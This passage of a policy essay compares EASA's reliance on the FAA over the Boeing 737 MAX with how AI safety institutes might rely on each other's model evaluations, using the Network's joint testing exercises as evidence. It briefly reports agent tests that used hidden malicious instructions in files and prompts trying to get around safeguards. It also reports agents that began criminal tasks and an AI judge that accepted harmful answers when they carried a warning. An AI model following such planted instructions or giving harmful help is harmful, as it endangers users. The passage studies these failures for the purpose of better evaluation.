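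The FAA and EASA both allow a manufacturer that modifies an old design to keep some parts under older standards if the change does not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed this rule correctly for the MAX, but that the rule dealt poorly with the combined effect of many small changes, with interactions between systems and with human factors. EASA later noted that the latest standard would have required a modern, centralised system for alerting the crew to faults, whereas the MAX kept the older style of separate warnings. Because EASA applied much the same rule as the FAA, its validation was likely to miss the same kinds of problem.

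However, EASA could probably have probed more in 2017. Its explanation of what went wrong is partly a defence of its own work, and its report contains evidence against that explanation. EASA had chosen to examine false airspeed readings, among other topics, and a faulty angle-of-attack sensor eventually leads the crew to the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed. When EASA evaluated the original procedure in a simulator after the crashes, it found that the procedure gave pilots too much to do. EASA had also looked at how Boeing applied the wiring rules, but later discovered that the wiring to the stabiliser broke them. EASA missed a fault in both of these areas despite choosing to examine them, so a lack of information about MCAS cannot be the whole explanation.

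EASA might also have found MCAS by asking its own questions, such as whether any automatic function could move a major control surface based on a single sensor's reading, though that question is easier to think of after two crashes. EASA could not have questioned Boeing about every system in such detail without repeating much of the FAA's certification, and the two authorities had made their agreement to avoid that repetition. The criticism is more convincing for the airspeed procedure, because EASA could have tested that more thoroughly within the review it was already doing.

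### How other authorities stopped relying on the FAA

Other authorities continued to rely on the FAA after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add flight manual instructions for dealing with a stabiliser that moves by itself. It warned that a false reading from one sensor could make the nose pitch down repeatedly, but it left the design unchanged and the aircraft in service. EASA endorsed and published the order the same day. In doing so, EASA accepted both the FAA's diagnosis, which was broadly correct, and its judgement that new instructions would make the risk acceptable for the time being.

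Foreign regulators stopped deferring to the FAA, the lead authority, within days of the second crash. On 11 March 2019 the FAA told foreign authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS and to pilot training, but it did not ground the aircraft. That same day, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the 737-8, the MAX version in both crashes. On 12 March EASA suspended all flights in Europe by the 737-8 and the slightly larger 737-9, including those by foreign airlines, because the evidence suggested that the two crashes had similar causes. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, and the FAA did so later that day.

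EASA also gained its own access to the evidence. It had followed the Lion Air investigation without an official role, but Ethiopia invited it to take part in the second investigation. An EASA investigator joined the specialists who read the flight recorders in Paris, and later travelled to Addis Ababa to help with the first analysis of the data.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. Canada and EASA did so in January 2021, each about 22 months after its own grounding. China approved the modified aircraft in December 2021, almost 33 months after its grounding order.

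### EASA's conditions

On 1 April 2019, less than three weeks after grounding the aircraft, EASA told the FAA that it would itself approve Boeing's changes to the software, cockpit displays and pilot training. It would also review the flight controls and the systems connected to them, in case Boeing had made similar mistakes elsewhere. Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, later wrote that EASA had planned from the start to ask Boeing and the FAA for information but to draw its own conclusions.

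EASA first established why the aircraft needed MCAS. It then audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplied the flight control computer, to check how they developed and tested safety-critical systems. Its pilots also flew failure scenarios in simulators, and some of their results differed from those in Boeing's documents.

The most serious new discovery was the wiring fault. Damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilots, even if MCAS had worked perfectly. EASA also reviewed the hazard analyses for six systems. It found nothing unsafe in them, but found enough problems to question whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods extended beyond MCAS. It was satisfied with other parts of Boeing's work, such as the method for deciding how much extra training pilots needed and the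 wiring of the new spoilers.

EASA let the aircraft return on 27 January 2021, on several conditions. Airlines had to install Boeing's new software so that no single sensor failure could cause a runaway stabiliser like those in the crashes. They had to separate the wiring, ensure pilots were warned when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave conflicting readings, and give every crew practical training. Each aircraft needed a sensor test and a flight without passengers before it went back into service.

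Some of EASA's restrictions came from its own tests. It banned the MAX from certain high-precision approaches because simulator tests had not fully shown that the aircraft could fly them accurately enough after a sensor failure. It also changed the assumption behind the lowest height at which pilots could use the autopilot. Boeing had assumed a pilot would notice a fault in half a second, and EASA required a full second.

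Even then, EASA relied partly on tests by the other authorities involved for one failure case, because the pandemic limited its test pilots' access to Boeing's engineering simulator. It planned to complete its own work after the aircraft had returned to service. The review was independent in the sense that EASA decided what evidence it needed and whose tests it would accept.

EASA's demands continued after the MAX returned to service. Boeing agreed to study within 12 months how well the cockpit warnings worked for pilots, and to consider within six months whether more emergency procedures belonged in the approved flight manual. It also agreed to develop a more reliable source of angle-of-attack data for the larger 737-10, or MAX 10, and then fit it to aircraft already in service. EASA classed these as long-term improvements and did not consider the aircraft unsafe without them. It said it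 would check the new sensor arrangement and several changes to Boeing's safety analysis when it validated the MAX 10.

### How much reliance survived

EASA stopped relying on a limited set of the FAA's findings. Its grounding order covered two versions of one aircraft, and other FAA-certified airliners kept flying in Europe. It stayed in the 2008 agreement and kept working with the FAA as lead authority during the review, alongside the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. Its doubts mainly concerned Boeing's hazard analyses, its assumptions about how pilots react and its process for developing complex systems. These doubts extended beyond the grounded aircraft, since EASA required better processes for the MAX 10 and all later 737s. However, it did not reopen every FAA certificate.

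The wider arrangement was still in place when GAO compared the two authorities in 2022. They still considered their certification systems compatible enough to accept each other's results. In 2016, before the crashes, they had adopted a plan to reduce validation work, and their stated aim was still for the validating authority eventually to accept the lead authority's decisions without further review. Both acknowledged that they were still some way from that goal.

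GAO also reported that the FAA had identified 48 of its requirements that were missing from EASA's rules, and that EASA had identified 63 of its own that were missing from the FAA's. Where both had a rule, the details could differ. The FAA requires an aircraft to be able to land safely after an eight-pound bird hits its tail, while EASA's rule specifies a four-pound bird. Boeing and Airbus said they design to the stricter requirement. A relying authority can manage such differences fairly easily because it can list them in advance and check them. The problems with MCAS, however, came mostly from how Boeing and the FAA had applied rules that the FAA and EASA shared.

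When the FAA and EASA interpret a shared rule differently, the lead authority's interpretation normally prevails, according to EASA officials. This does not apply if the relying authority has already recorded the subject as an area of special interest. EASA therefore has a strong reason to extend its list of these areas after the MAX, since a subject missing from the list gets less scrutiny and EASA has less say in disagreements about it.

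The comparison does not show that the remaining reliance was safe. GAO examined policies and procedures and said it could not tell whether either system produced safer aircraft. It also found that the FAA's reforms were far from finished. The US Transportation Department's inspector general had made 14 recommendations on certification and delegation in February 2021, and by April 2022 the department had closed one of them. In a 2020 law, Congress required the FAA to review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind any critical design feature of a large passenger aircraft before delegating work on it. This addresses the kind of mistake Boeing made with its four-second estimate, if the FAA has people who can recognise a bad assumption.

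The next versions of the MAX are a test of how the two authorities work together now. In June 2026 Chris Rocheleau, the FAA's deputy administrator, expected EASA to validate the MAX 7 and MAX 10 at the same time as the FAA certified them or very soon afterwards. EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, thought the work was going well and called the MAX 10's entry into service a priority, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La certification des 737 MAX 7 et 10 par la FAA* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August, according to Semafor's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 Max 7*, and has also certified the MAX 10.

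The best way to judge how much EASA relies on the FAA would be to look at which of Boeing's analyses EASA's engineers examined and what they asked Boeing to change. The timing of the approvals would be a weaker sign. The two authorities approved the original MAX in the same month, when EASA knew little about MCAS. This time their approvals could come close together even if EASA had not gone back to deferring, because it had published a list of what it wanted to check more than five years in advance and could do much of that work while the FAA was still doing its own.

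The MAX 10 appears to have the improved angle-of-attack system that EASA had asked for. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reported that the aircraft has an enhanced system intended to address safety concerns from the two crashes and is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. The FAA's plan gives operators of existing MAX aircraft until October 2029 to install a system that deals with false angle-of-attack readings. By then, the MAX will have been back in service in Europe for more than eight years.

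## Whether the lesson of the MAX carries over to AI

Writers on AI policy were citing the MAX within a year of the second crash. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) used it to warn against letting companies regulate themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concluded from it that AI companies need genuinely independent auditors, and that auditors without their own technical expertise risk becoming "rubber stamps".

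These lessons concern a company and whoever examines it. A government that accepts another government's finding is one step further from the product, and applying the MAX to its situation takes a longer argument:

1. Foreign aviation authorities could not see the flaw in the MAX because they inherited the FAA's picture of the aircraft.
2. The FAA's picture came largely from Boeing.
3. AI institutes that accept one another's results would be in the same position.
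4. They should therefore not accept results without their own means of checking them.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that an authority with its own means of checking would have found the flaw.

### What foreign authorities knew about MCAS

Some foreign authorities knew more about MCAS than this argument suggests. Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, evaluated the proposed training for MAX pilots in October 2017, according to its *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021). It published its findings the following January. When it grounded the aircraft in 2019, ANAC pointed out that it had asked for training on MCAS and had required evidence of training before the MAX could start flying in Brazil.

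EASA also noted, in a February 2016 document, that in some flight conditions the electric switches on the control column could not keep the aircraft properly trimmed, so pilots might have to turn a wheel by hand. It accepted this partly because the conditions were rare and partly because it expected procedures and training to explain them. Global News' *U.S. and Europe regulators knew Boeing 737 MAX's nose angle might not* (2019) reported that the Lion Air pilots had faced similar conditions, and that an American Airlines manual for the MAX did not specify when pilots might need the wheel. European regulators at first disagreed with the FAA's view on additional training but eventually went along with it, according to a press article in Open Oregon's *Behind the Lion Air Crash Tech Writing Ethics* (2022).

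David Turnbull, Transport Canada's director of aircraft certification, told members of parliament in November 2020 that his team had asked about MCAS during its original review but had not received a full explanation of what the system did. "We did dig into that, but we were satisfied with the answer," he said, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #7 for Transport, Infrastructure and Communities*. Earlier that year he had told the same committee that Transport Canada "did not have cause to dig any deeper", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #3 for Transport, Infrastructure and Communities*. The two accounts differ on how hard Transport Canada looked, but in both it accepted an explanation that left out the dangerous part.

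None of these authorities had found the flaw. ANAC's statement mentions training on MCAS but not the single sensor that could trigger it, and Brazil's only MAX operator kept flying the aircraft until the day after the second crash. EASA had identified a weakness in how pilots could recover, but did not understand that MCAS might force them to. So the first claim in the argument is too strong. Foreign authorities could see that MCAS existed and could have asked more about it, but they inherited the belief that it did not matter much.

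### How much of the picture came from Boeing

Boeing encouraged that belief. Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement* quotes a company memo about treating MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a function the 737 already had. This would avoid extra work on training and maintenance manuals. Boeing checked the idea with an authorised representative, who acted for the FAA in certification, and the representative agreed.

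The same description later appeared in Canada, where Turnbull told a House of Commons committee that the speed-trim system "includes MCAS" and that its role was to help pilots identify a stall, not to protect the aircraft from one (*TRAN Committee Meeting*, 2020). He said a stall protection system would have had to meet a much higher standard of design integrity. The description may have been technically correct, but it made a new and powerful function easier to mistake for a small change to a familiar one.

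One could object that this understates the FAA's responsibility. Every authority starts with the manufacturer's documents, and the FAA had the legal power to demand better ones. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* cites a 2012 government inspector general's investigation that upheld complaints from FAA staff that their managers were ignoring or overriding efforts to hold Boeing accountable. More information would not have helped much if managers were unwilling to act on it.

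This is a good objection, but it does not help a foreign authority, which would have received the same reassuring findings either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If the FAA mainly lacked information, another authority with better information might have caught the problem, but if the FAA was unwilling to confront Boeing, the obvious remedy is to fix the FAA.

### How an AI evaluation differs from an aircraft certificate

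AI institutes have one advantage over the FAA because they usually run their own tests. But they still have to trust the developer to tell them which version of the model they are testing.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, which reflect how far auditors depend on the company for information. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and the upper two levels are not yet feasible. An institute that accepts another's score today may get a sound measurement, but it also accepts the developer's account of what the other institute measured.

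Aviation authorities certify an aircraft against a detailed list of requirements. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for advanced AI models based on the FAA's type certificate. Each model would have a similar list, and its developer would plan experiments to show that the model met every item. The paper argues that AI suits this approach in some respects, since developers build models in well-defined stages and only a few models would need approval. However, it acknowledges that it is hard to write a complete list of requirements for AI and to design experiments that show a model meets them.

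International standards have not filled this gap quickly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that standards bodies had focused on terminology and, more recently, risk management, and that measurement and product testing needed more work. These bodies typically revise a standard every five years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

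The lack of shared rules makes reliance riskier, because two institutes can mean different things when they say a model passed. One small benefit is that a relying institute has to read what the other tested. EASA and the FAA had such similar rules that each could more easily assume the other had applied them the way it would have.

Relying on an AI institute is also riskier because institutes have a much shorter track record. Before 2018, aviation authorities could judge from decades of flights by FAA-certified aircraft that the agency's findings were usually right. A government relying on an AI institute can read its methods, but has few past findings to compare with what happened after release.

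A manufacturer needs approval to change a certified aircraft design, but designs still change over time. The MAX, for example, derives from a 1960s aircraft.

AI models and the software around them change much more often than aircraft do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when an important one no longer holds. Without such a limit, a government might rely on a finding about a product that no longer exists.

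The software surrounding an AI model is a problem even if the model stays the same. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe the MAX crashes as failures of system integration, meaning that the system's parts, including its human operators, did not work together properly. They argue that AI has the same weakness because most evaluations cover only the model. One study they cite found that more than 57% of responsible AI measures targeted the model, and only 3% the full system.

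Suppose a British institute finds that a model gives reliable medical answers, and a Canadian hospital connects the model to its prescription records. The British finding is little evidence of whether the combined system will confuse two patients. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that consider how AI systems fit together. About two-thirds proposed or outlined a method instead of applying an existing one, so institutes have few tested methods to borrow.

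Davis and colleagues present aerospace as a model, partly because it requires tests at the same level as the possible fault, so a possible fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. That principle is useful for AI. Their claim that aerospace also relies on independent, external auditors is harder to reconcile with the MAX, because Boeing's own staff did much of the certification work.

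Frequent changes have one safety advantage, which is that a developer running a model on its own computers can correct a fault for all users at once, whereas airlines had to modify each MAX. But the developer can introduce a new fault as quickly, and it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. Overall, frequent change makes it riskier to rely on a finding that has no expiry date.

An FAA certificate is binding, while most AI institutes' reports are advisory. A mistaken AI finding is therefore less dangerous in itself, because it does not automatically put a product on the market. A government that relies on a report can also treat it as one piece of evidence, without having to accept or reject a foreign approval.

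The lack of legal force also has drawbacks. *Certified Safe* argues that companies share more safety information with a regulator whose approval they need. An institute without that power may have to base its report on whatever the developer offers. If it later discovers a mistake, it also can't order the system out of use the way an aviation regulator can ground a plane. An advisory finding is therefore probably more likely to be wrong than an approval, though a mistake in it does less harm. A government that treats the finding as an approval accepts both the higher risk of error and the greater harm.

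Nicholas Robinson, Transport Canada's head of civil aviation, told the committee that certifying the Airbus A220, a Canadian design, had taken more than 150,000 hours of work. Turnbull added that such a project lasts six years, which works out to roughly 14 people working full-time throughout. No relying authority could repeat this work for every foreign aircraft.

An AI institute can repeat an automated test at a tiny fraction of that cost if it has access to the model and the test materials. It can also change the prompts or allow more attempts to see whether the original result changes. This makes reliance safer because the institute can check a few important results and accept the rest with more confidence, although rerunning a badly designed test would repeat its mistakes.

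AI institutes would therefore have weaker grounds than EASA had in 2017 for accepting a finding unchecked, because they lack shared rules and a long record. But they could check one with far fewer resources, provided they have access to the model.

### Whether having the means to check is enough

The usual argument against independent checking is that it defeats the purpose of reliance. Turnbull told the committee that if each authority interpreted the same rule differently, a manufacturer would effectively have to recertify its aircraft every time someone asked a new question. AI developers could make a similar complaint if ten institutes each demanded a full evaluation before release.

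But an authority can be equipped to check any finding without checking them all. It needs staff who can understand the evidence, a right to see the raw results, and enough access to test the points that worry it. Validation was supposed to work this way. For an AI institute, testing a sample would cost much less than testing everything.

The harder problem is that Canada already had the means to check and still approved the MAX. Robinson described Canada as one of four global leaders in aircraft certification. During its review, Transport Canada used a formal "concern paper" to ask how Boeing had shown that the aircraft complied with a rule on stalls. The question was still open in June 2017, when Boeing wanted approval in time to deliver its aircraft. Transport Canada approved the MAX anyway and put the question off until its review of the next version, the 737-9.

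Stephanie Kusie, a Conservative member of the committee, accused the department of giving in to commercial pressure. Turnbull answered that authorities often leave such papers open. He said his team had first decided that this one did not raise a safety concern, and that the eventual answer had satisfied them. He also denied that the paper related directly to the causes of the crashes. He may be right, but the episode shows that an authority with good engineers can approve a product before it gets the answer to a reasonable question. An AI institute would face the same temptation with a popular model due for release the following week.

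It is also uncertain whether more work would have found the flaw. When a committee member asked Turnbull whether 150,000 hours of review would have found it, he replied, "Oh yes, indeed." But he was speaking in hindsight, and the FAA had missed the problem as the lead authority. *Certification Issues Revealed by the 737 Max Crisis*, an article in the journal Air and Space Law, points out that European certification relies on the same delegation and trust as American certification. A second full certification might have repeated some of the first one's mistakes.

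The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than intended. Institutes should keep enough skill and access to check the findings that matter most to them, particularly those about anything new in a model, and be prepared to withhold acceptance until they get an adequate answer. A government with no evaluators of its own cannot do even this, and can only choose whose findings to trust.

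### Too much reliance or a failed lead authority

People who agree on what happened to the MAX still disagree about the remedy. Patrick Ky of EASA thought authorities had come to rely on one another too much. In September 2019 he predicted that they would want a second opinion and said the crisis could lead to a "very strong change" in the hierarchy between them, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA EASA Relationship* (2019).

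As EASA prepared to let the MAX fly again, Ky told the European Parliament that the agency had been steadily reducing its involvement in projects approved by the FAA and had now stopped reducing it. Air Freight News' *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears* reported that closer scrutiny would also apply to aircraft from Canada and Brazil. The FAA, not the Canadian or Brazilian authorities, had certified the MAX, so EASA seems to have changed its mind about relying on other regulators in general. Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same* reported that Ky admitted the closer scrutiny would delay certification.

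American officials defended the existing system. Days after the second crash, the FAA said its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA to face scrutiny over safety requirements* (2019). In 2021 two Republican congressmen, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, objected to Ky's plans and praised the FAA's "gold-standard" processes. Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, told them that a foreign authority could always apply additional scrutiny, but could reasonably insist on only so much under an agreement like the one between the United States and the EU. He argued that less duplication let both sides concentrate on new technology and the biggest risks. AIN's *Dickson* (2021) reported the exchange.

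A critic of the FAA can accept much of this defence and see the MAX as one authority's failure within a system that usually works very well. On this view, governments should repair that authority and keep relying on it. Brundage and colleagues also praise aviation's "exceptional" safety record while severely criticising how the FAA delegated work to Boeing. For AI, they recommend better examiners, and they want private auditors under public oversight because governments struggle to match industry salaries. *Certified Safe* goes further and uses the FAA's process as its template.

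Aviation authorities have mostly acted as if the second reading were correct. Within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, Canada introduced extra pilot training beyond what other countries required. About a week later, on 19 November 2018, it signed a plan with the FAA to reduce, and perhaps eliminate, in-depth technical work by the validating authority, as a member of parliament pointed out in a hearing recorded by openparliament.ca. In June 2025 American and European officials were again discussing a roadmap for accepting each other's certificates, according to EASA (2025). Even Ky later told Aviation Week (*Ky*) that the existing agreements provided "a very good framework" and that certification was a matter of people and expertise. He seems to have wanted his experts to do more within the existing system.

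However, the FAA's excellent record is a weaker argument than it seems, because it covers only American aviation. *Certified Safe* supports its praise of the FAA by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people killed on the MAX, who were flying with Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. A lead authority can have an outstanding record at home while its worst mistake kills passengers in the countries that rely on it.

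A foreign government also cannot reform the lead authority. Congress could change how the FAA delegates work, but EASA could only decide how closely to check the results, and it would have had to keep checking to know whether the reforms had worked. An improved FAA is therefore a reason for a relying authority to reduce its checks gradually, after it has seen the improvement itself.

In AI, the case for trusting the system and repairing the lead authority is weaker still, because there is no long record of reliable findings to defend. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a different way to hold a lead authority to account: an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise national AI rules and monitor countries' compliance. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced AI chips.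 That might persuade many governments to accept inspection, but it would put less pressure on the United States, whose own export controls the proposal builds on and whose institute other countries would most want to check.

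## How an authority earns reliance

A government can have three grounds for relying on another authority's findings. The authority may have a record of being right. Someone may have audited its staff, methods and independence. Or the government may have tested the same product and reached the same result. Each ground misses mistakes that the others might catch, so the government is safer with more than one.

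### A record of correct findings

A regulator's track record is usually the easiest basis for reliance, because the relying authority only has to compare past findings with what happened afterwards. But AI institutes don't yet have the decades of results that aviation authorities can look back on.

Even a fairly long record without known mistakes doesn't show that an institute's error rate is very low. Suppose an institute has issued 40 findings that a model could not carry out some dangerous task, and none has turned out to be wrong. An institute that made mistakes 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 40 right in a row, so the record can't rule out an error rate that high. The calculation also holds only if somebody would have noticed a mistake, and a criminal who gets useful help from a model has every reason to keep quiet about it.

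An authority's record is also a better guide to its reliability on familiar products than on new ones. The FAA had an excellent record in 2017, but Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. Similarly, an institute that has judged many chatbots correctly may have little experience with agents.

Institutes can make their records more useful by publishing findings that others can check later. "This version of the model, with these tools and ten attempts, took control of six of 20 practice networks" is much easier to check than "low cyber risk", because outside researchers can try similar networks once the developer releases the model. The institute can then report whether those researchers got further than it did.

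### How the US came to accept European factory inspections

An audit doesn't require years of waiting for results, but it can take years to arrange. The United States and the EU took two decades to turn an agreement on medicines inspections into a working system.

Medicines regulators inspect factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules covering areas such as cleanliness, record-keeping and quality control. American and European inspectors often visited the same factories. In 1998 the two sides signed a mutual recognition agreement so that each could use the other's inspection reports. It gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a three-year transition period to decide whether European inspectorates were equivalent to its own. The FDA did not finish in time, and the two sides never fully implemented this part of the agreement.

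They made more progress after Congress passed a law in 2012 that let the FDA rely on foreign inspectors it considered capable of meeting American requirements. Showing that a particular inspectorate could meet those requirements was easier than showing that two systems were equivalent, which the FDA had previously had to do.

From 2014, FDA staff observed inspectors from some European countries auditing the inspectorate of another. The FDA then assessed each EU member state separately, including its laws, conflict-of-interest rules, inspector training and sample inspection reports. The European Commission assessed the FDA in turn and confirmed in June 2017 that it was capable.

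The new arrangement took effect in November 2017, when the FDA had approved eight inspectorates. It approved the rest in batches, finishing in July 2019 with Slovakia, the last of the 28 countries then in the EU. Both sides kept the right to inspect a factory themselves, and at first they left out some products, including human vaccines. They expected the arrangement mainly to let them send more inspectors to factories elsewhere, such as those in India and China.

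The FDA assessed the member states one at a time even though they all applied the same EU rules. AI institutes have far less in common, so a government should not treat membership of the Network as evidence that an institute is competent. The government would need to ask who ran the institute's tests, how many people could understand the results, and whether the institute had ever published a finding that a developer or the institute's own government disliked.

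An audit can show that an authority is able to do good work, but not that it did so on a particular product. An audit of the FAA might still have helped with the Boeing 737 MAX if it had covered staffing as well as rules. The FAA's rules would have compared well with EASA's, but the agency had two technical people supervising each Boeing aircraft programme. AI audits would also go out of date sooner than factory audits, because the institutes' methods change as quickly as the models do.

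### Certifying a country's oversight of AI

If each of the Network's ten members audited the other nine, they would carry out 90 audits. A single international body could cover all ten members with ten audits.

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed such a body in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or individual models. It would check whether a country's oversight of civilian AI met international minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. The organisation could make both trade rules a condition of certification, so each new member would add to the pressure on uncertified countries.

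The proposal draws on existing bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits how well countries oversee aviation but leaves them to approve aircraft. An AI body that worked this way would not need to handle any models. That would make it cheaper to run and less of a threat to companies' secrets, so governments might accept it more readily.

The organisation would first need standards to certify against. Trager and colleagues recognise this and expect the system to develop as countries agree on the risks and on minimum rules. But countries that can't yet agree on which test scores indicate danger would find it hard to agree on what counts as good oversight.

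It would also be difficult to refuse certification to a country whose models everyone already uses. The United States could be the hardest case, since other governments would be threatening to cut themselves off from most of the best closed models. Import bans would be hard to enforce too, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's AI to design a pump.

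A relying authority could infer little about any one finding from even a strict certificate. ICAO was already auditing countries when the FAA certified the MAX, but country-level audits were unlikely to reveal that a single sensor could trigger MCAS. Certification would be most useful to a government with no evaluators, which currently has to choose whose findings to trust based on little besides reputation.

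### When three institutes ran the same test

Two institutes that test the same model can compare their results directly. The American and British institutes did some of this in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Both institutes tested cyber, biological and software development abilities, but each mostly used its own tests. Together they tested more than either could alone. But neither could confirm the other's scores, because any difference could have come from the tests.

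The Network's pilot exercise in November 2024 was a better check on the evaluators. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published, on the same public benchmarks. They chose easy, well-known tests because they wanted to learn about the testing process rather than the model.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the model on a benchmark of school maths problems. Each put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the final American and British scores were 96.4% and 94.8%.

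The institutes shared their code and logs and went through the model's answers together. They traced the difference to the limit on answer length and to how the software extracted the final answer from the text, which nobody could have worked out from the scores alone. Singapore's first result had implied that the model failed about one problem in ten. The corrected score was 96.2%, or about one failure in 26 problems.

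The institutes also got different scores on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, to see whether the model would invent answers. This time nobody had made a mistake, but the institutes had prompted the model differently. The British institute gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. With four examples added, Singapore's institute got 77.5. The American institute spent more time refining its prompt, gave detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the score was 82.7.

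The British and American institutes reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but their scores were more than nine points apart. A relying authority that trusted either margin would have been far too confident, because the margins did not account for the effect of using a different prompt. Both scores were accurate, but the British one was closer to what a casual user might get, and the American one was closer to what the model could do for someone who put in the effort. For dangerous abilities, what the model can do with effort usually matters more, since an attacker will put in that effort.

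The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have caused some of the gap.

### Who decides whether an answer is safe

The Network's next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK in February 2025, showed that evaluators can also disagree about how to score the same answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked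 its judgements.

On average, the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English. The AI judge was much less consistent. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, and the disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

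Human reviewers also had difficulties. The Canadian institute reviewed the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. It noted that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. Reviewers in a country with a longer copyright term could also be right to mark the same answer differently.

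Scoring became harder still in July 2025, when the Network tested AI agents. In the part that Singapore led, agents worked on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller about 23%.

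These pass rates came from human reviewers. The two AI judges disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. For example, an agent sometimes began a criminal task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The reviewers failed it because it had started the task, but some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. The reviewers also disagreed with each other on some cases, such as whether an agent could send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

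A relying authority needs to know who did the scoring as well as the score itself. If one institute uses an AI judge and another uses human reviewers, their scores for the same answers could differ by more than 20 points.

### Settings that mattered and settings that did not

The UK led the other part of the July exercise, which tested how well two open models could solve hacking puzzles. British, Australian and EU evaluators first agreed on a common set-up. They then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score.

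Many of the changes made little difference. Doubling the allowance for each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) produced almost no extra successes. Neither rewording the agents' instructions nor removing one of their tools had a statistically significant effect, partly because the agents found ways around the missing tool. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Both models solved more than half of the puzzles in one benchmark but only about a tenth in the other.

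Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, one model's average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39%, while the other's barely changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that the second model was less affected because other settings limited its randomness. Two evaluators could therefore report the same temperature but run their models under quite different conditions.

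The results section of the exercise's report identifies the sensitive model as Model E, but the list of key findings at the end mistakenly names Model F. An institute that read only that list would have adjusted the wrong model.

These results may not hold for stronger models. The two models in this exercise often failed because they repeated the same ideas or gave up, and more computing doesn't help much with that. A more capable model might use the extra computing well, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could then understate its abilities.

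### Why agreement can mislead

Institutes get more comparable results when they use the same methods. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reported that in the February exercise the institutes agreed on their cyber prompts in advance and used the same software, which made the logs quicker to review than in the pilot.

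Institutes that use the same methods also share the same mistakes. The instructions for one hacking puzzle in the July exercise told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. On the benchmark that contained these puzzles, a keyword search found signs of similar technical problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A stronger model might have found a way around these faults, but any institute that ran the same puzzles would have had them too, so ten institutes could have agreed on a score that was too low.

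Agreement among the institutes is better evidence when they first run an identical test, which catches mistakes like Singapore's, and each then tries to get a different result with its own prompts, tools and puzzles. The July exercise came close to this, although all the evaluators used the same two benchmarks. The version they used of the harder benchmark came from CAISI, which did not take part.

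### What the Network now asks evaluators to do

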